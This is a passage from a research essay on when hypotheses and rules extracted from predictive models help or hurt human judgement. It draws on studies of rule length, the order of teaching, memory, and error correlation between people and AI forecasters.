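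### People use the rule in the wrong place

Someone who is right 65% of the time unaided can avoid losing three points to the rule in the worked example by using it only when unsure. Suppose this person feels sure about half of the pairs, and is right on 75% of those and 55% of the others. The rule, as this person reads it, is right 62% of the time in both halves.

| How the person uses the rule | Accuracy |
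|---|---|
| Never | 65% |
| On every pair | 62% |
| Only when unsure | 68.5% |

Readers who understand a hypothesis equally well can lose 3 points of accuracy or gain 3.5, depending on their policy for using it. Readers can't learn which policy to adopt from a bare list of hypotheses, and asking them to use the hypotheses in an experiment may push them toward the worst one.

A player in the trials by Ai made a similar mistake, moving to stop the opponent from completing a different line when the player could have won at once. Blocking is usually sensible, but not in that position. Given only that move, a rule-learning program reconstructed a strategy of blocking the opponent, which didn't match what the lesson had taught. A reader can also apply a rule backwards, as some people may have done in the Diplomacy study with hypotheses about behaviour becoming rarer.

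An experiment can detect such errors by giving the same items to two groups, one that answers unaided and reports its confidence, and one that answers with the hypotheses. If people are dropping their own better cues, accuracy will fall most on items that unaided people usually get right with confidence and for which a hypothesis suggests the wrong answer. A third group could receive the hypotheses plus an instruction to rely on them only when unsure. If this group does better than the second, the second group was using the hypotheses in cases where people should have relied on their own judgment.

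### The set is too long to hold in mind

The clearest evidence that a correct rule can do harm comes from the disguised version of noughts and crosses, which Ai calls the Island Game. Nine territories are spread across three islands and marked with resource symbols. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. These winning combinations match the lines in noughts and crosses but are much harder to recognize.

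A program learned rules for positions that a player can win in one, two or three moves. To win in one, the player completes a line. A player has a pair when they hold two territories on a line and the third is free. To win in two, the player makes a move that leaves them with two pairs and the opponent with none. The rule for winning in three is longer. The player creates exactly one pair, which the opponent then blocks, and the resulting position must be one the player can win in two.

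The main comparison involved 58 online workers whose initial scores were neither very high nor very low. All practised on nine positions and saw the correct moves. Half also saw explanations based on the program's rules.

| Positions won in | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|
| One move | No significant difference |
| Two moves | Better than practice alone (p = 0.028) |
| Three moves | Performance fell (p = 0.005) |

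Ai explains this pattern with the cognitive window, which has two limits. One concerns learning. It treats the learner as someone searching through all the rules that could be built from the available parts. For a rule with *n* clauses, the number of possibilities is

$$m^{n}\,p^{(1+j)n}$$

where *m* is the number of templates for a clause, *p* the number of basic concepts and *j* the largest number of conditions in a clause. The Island Game has four templates, two concepts and up to two conditions, so every extra clause multiplies the possibilities by 32. There are about a thousand rules with two clauses, a million with four and 34 billion with seven, the length of the rule for winning in three. Ai predicts harm when the number exceeds what a group can handle, because people then learn only part of the rule and act on the fragment.

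The other limit is that applying the rule must take clearly less mental work than solving the problem directly, or the rule won't help. Ai estimates this work by counting the symbols a person must keep track of. A board counts as 10 symbols, one for the board itself and one for each square. For a position that can be won in one move, the rule amounts to little more than "look for a winning move", which people do anyway, and the explanations didn't help there.

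The account fits the results, but the evidence for it is thin. Ai inferred the limits (about two clauses for the online workers and four for a small group of students) from how much of the strategy the participants could describe afterwards, so the limits come from the same trials whose results they explain. The formula also applies only to logical rules. For headlines, the useful part is the general idea that a hypothesis has to be short enough to learn in full and easier to apply than the judgement people already make.

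Long rules hurt accuracy less when people can look at them. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) asked people to use rules about the food or medicine that suited imaginary aliens, so that nobody could draw on prior knowledge. The rules stayed on the screen. People took about one second longer for each additional line and about six seconds longer for each newly defined concept. They were 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept had its own name and definition than when it was spelled out wherever it occurred. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy.

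That is reassuring about long lists, but only for careful readers with plenty of time. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed and kept only 367 of 900, excluding mainly people who had failed the practice questions. Each rule also gave a definite answer, so participants never had to weigh rules against each other.

*Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping* (Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to holding coverage fixed while changing how easy a rule is to use. The researchers taught 186 people to decide whether a vehicle approaching a simulated military checkpoint was hostile. Each person learned the same rule in one of three formats: a short decision tree that often gives an answer after one or two questions, a complete tree that always asks all three, or a table of every combination. The formats classify every vehicle identically, so they would score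 the same on any measure of predictive power.

| Format | Rule misapplied | Average recall score | Recalled perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tree | 10.1% | 98.0% | 93.5% |
| Complete tree | 12.6% | 91.0% | 79.0% |
| Table | 13.1% | 82.3% | 48.4% |

People took a surprise recall test 12 to 15 minutes after they had finished practising. The differences in how well they applied the rule are modest. If the rule were right 70% of the time, people with the short tree would be right in 66% of cases and people with the table in about 65%. The differences in how well they remembered it are much larger, which matters if people have to work without the rule in front of them.

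The order of teaching also affects how well people learn. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, taught a sorting method to people with no background in programming. Participants learned better when they studied how to merge two sorted groups before they studied sorting than in the reverse order. If a list of hypotheses is too long to take in at once, people might learn more from it in instalments.

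Brevity may also explain why the experts' explanations helped some learners more than the machine-written ones in the 2025 trial on circuit faults. The experts gave only the core rule, while the machine-written explanations were longer and more elaborate. Ai and colleagues note that the language models rating the explanations did not penalize the extra complexity. Some highly rated explanations were also wrong about the strategy, and the researchers had to reject them by hand.

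An experiment can isolate the effect of length by randomly assigning people to a short or a long list and, separately, to keep the list during the test or have it removed beforehand. If the long list helps only while it is visible, memory is the obstacle. If it doesn't help even then, people are probably having trouble weighing the hypotheses. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by showing people three of 20 hypotheses, but no group saw all 20, so it is unclear whether the other 17 would have helped or hindered them.

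### Gains from hypotheses that cover little

The disagreement can also run the other way. Suppose one headline asks the reader a question in 20% of pairs, and in those pairs it wins only 35% of the time. People like questions and choose that headline 80% of the time, so they are right in

$$0.80 \times 0.35 + 0.20 \times 0.65 = 0.41$$

of these pairs. After reading that questions put people off, they always choose the other headline and are right in 65%. That is a gain of 24 points on a fifth of the pairs, or 4.8 points overall. If their unaided accuracy across all pairs was 55% and the predictor's is 75%, this one hypothesis closes 24% of the gap.

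The rule's coverage is only 12%. It does 15 points better than a coin toss on a fifth of the pairs, so it adds 3 points to the naive guess, whereas the predictor adds 25. The human gain is larger than the rule's margin over chance because people were doing worse than chance on these pairs. A researcher who ranked hypotheses by coverage could easily drop this one in favour of something that people already know.

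A hypothesis can also prompt people to use information that is unavailable to both the predictor and the checker. The hypothesis "The winning headline names someone who is in the news" has little coverage if the checker is given only the headline and has no information about who was in the news that week, but an editor who reads the hypothesis may remember. In the lens equation, such knowledge belongs to $C$ because it improves a person's judgements but isn't among the measured cues.

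This is probably uncommon in the tasks that psychologists have studied. Kaufmann and colleagues report that earlier research found an average $C$ of 0.08. With their averages for the other terms, this $C$ adds about 0.03 to the correlation between judgements and outcome. The contribution could be larger for experts with a lot of private information, such as a doctor who has met the patient. Researchers could test this by giving the same hypothesis to people with and without the extra knowledge, for example by using current headlines for one group and ten-year-old headlines for another.

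### When people and the predictor make the same mistakes

A hypothesis helps most if it is right where people are wrong. The more mistakes a predictor shares with people, the fewer of their mistakes its hypotheses can correct. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) studies a related problem mathematically, in which a person sees an AI's prediction and decides how far to rely on it. The paper treats the person's prediction and the AI's as noisy measurements of the same quantity.

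If the person knows exactly how accurate the AI is, any information that the person doesn't already have can improve their predictions. People seldom know this. If they know only that the AI's accuracy is above some minimum, they can be certain of benefiting when

$$\gamma < \delta\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\phi_H \mid \theta)}{\mathrm{Var}(\phi_H)}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the largest plausible covariance between the person's errors and the AI's, and $\delta$ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's prediction and the truth. The fraction is the share of the variation in the person's own predictions that is noise. If $\delta$ is 0.4 and half of that variation is noise, $\gamma$ has to be below 0.2. If the person is a better judge and only a quarter is noise, $\gamma$ has to be below 0.1. When the errors are negatively correlated, the condition always holds.

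Byun and Wilder measured these correlations for forecasts by people and by GPT-5 models. The correlation between the errors was 0.216 for the effect sizes of 43 social science experiments and 0.963 on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events. Something unusual in the sample or the scoring may have inflated the ForecastBench correlation. The mean squared errors there were 0.51 for people and 0.45 for the model, while answering "50%" to every yes-or-no question would give an error of at most 0.25.

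The researchers also tried to make the model's errors more different from people's, for instance by telling it to take a contrarian view or to look for what people might miss. The two sets of errors became negatively correlated in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task, the contrarian prompt on the social science experiments. The model's forecasts became less accurate there, but combining them with people's forecasts gave an error of 0.0049, slightly lower than the 0.0051 with the original prompt and the 0.0052 for people's forecasts alone, after adjustment for bias.

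These results concern predictions, and a hypothesis taken from a predictor needn't repeat all of its errors. But readers of hypotheses are in a similar position, since they rarely know how reliable each one is. It therefore makes sense to choose hypotheses for what they add to people's answers, by changing the starting point of the coverage formula from a naive guess to people's unaided judgement:

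$$\frac{\text{performance of people and hypotheses} - \text{performance of people}}{\text{performance of people and predictor} - \text{performance of people}}$$

A regression combines the sources in each case, so people only have to give their unaided answers. In the mug-shot study, the two new features score about 47% on this measure, based on the R-squared values for the 15 legal practitioners, but a figure from so few people is very uncertain. The measure accounts for what people already know and for the errors they share with the predictor. The checker still reads the features and the regression still sets the weights, so the measure can't be used to predict whether people could do either themselves.
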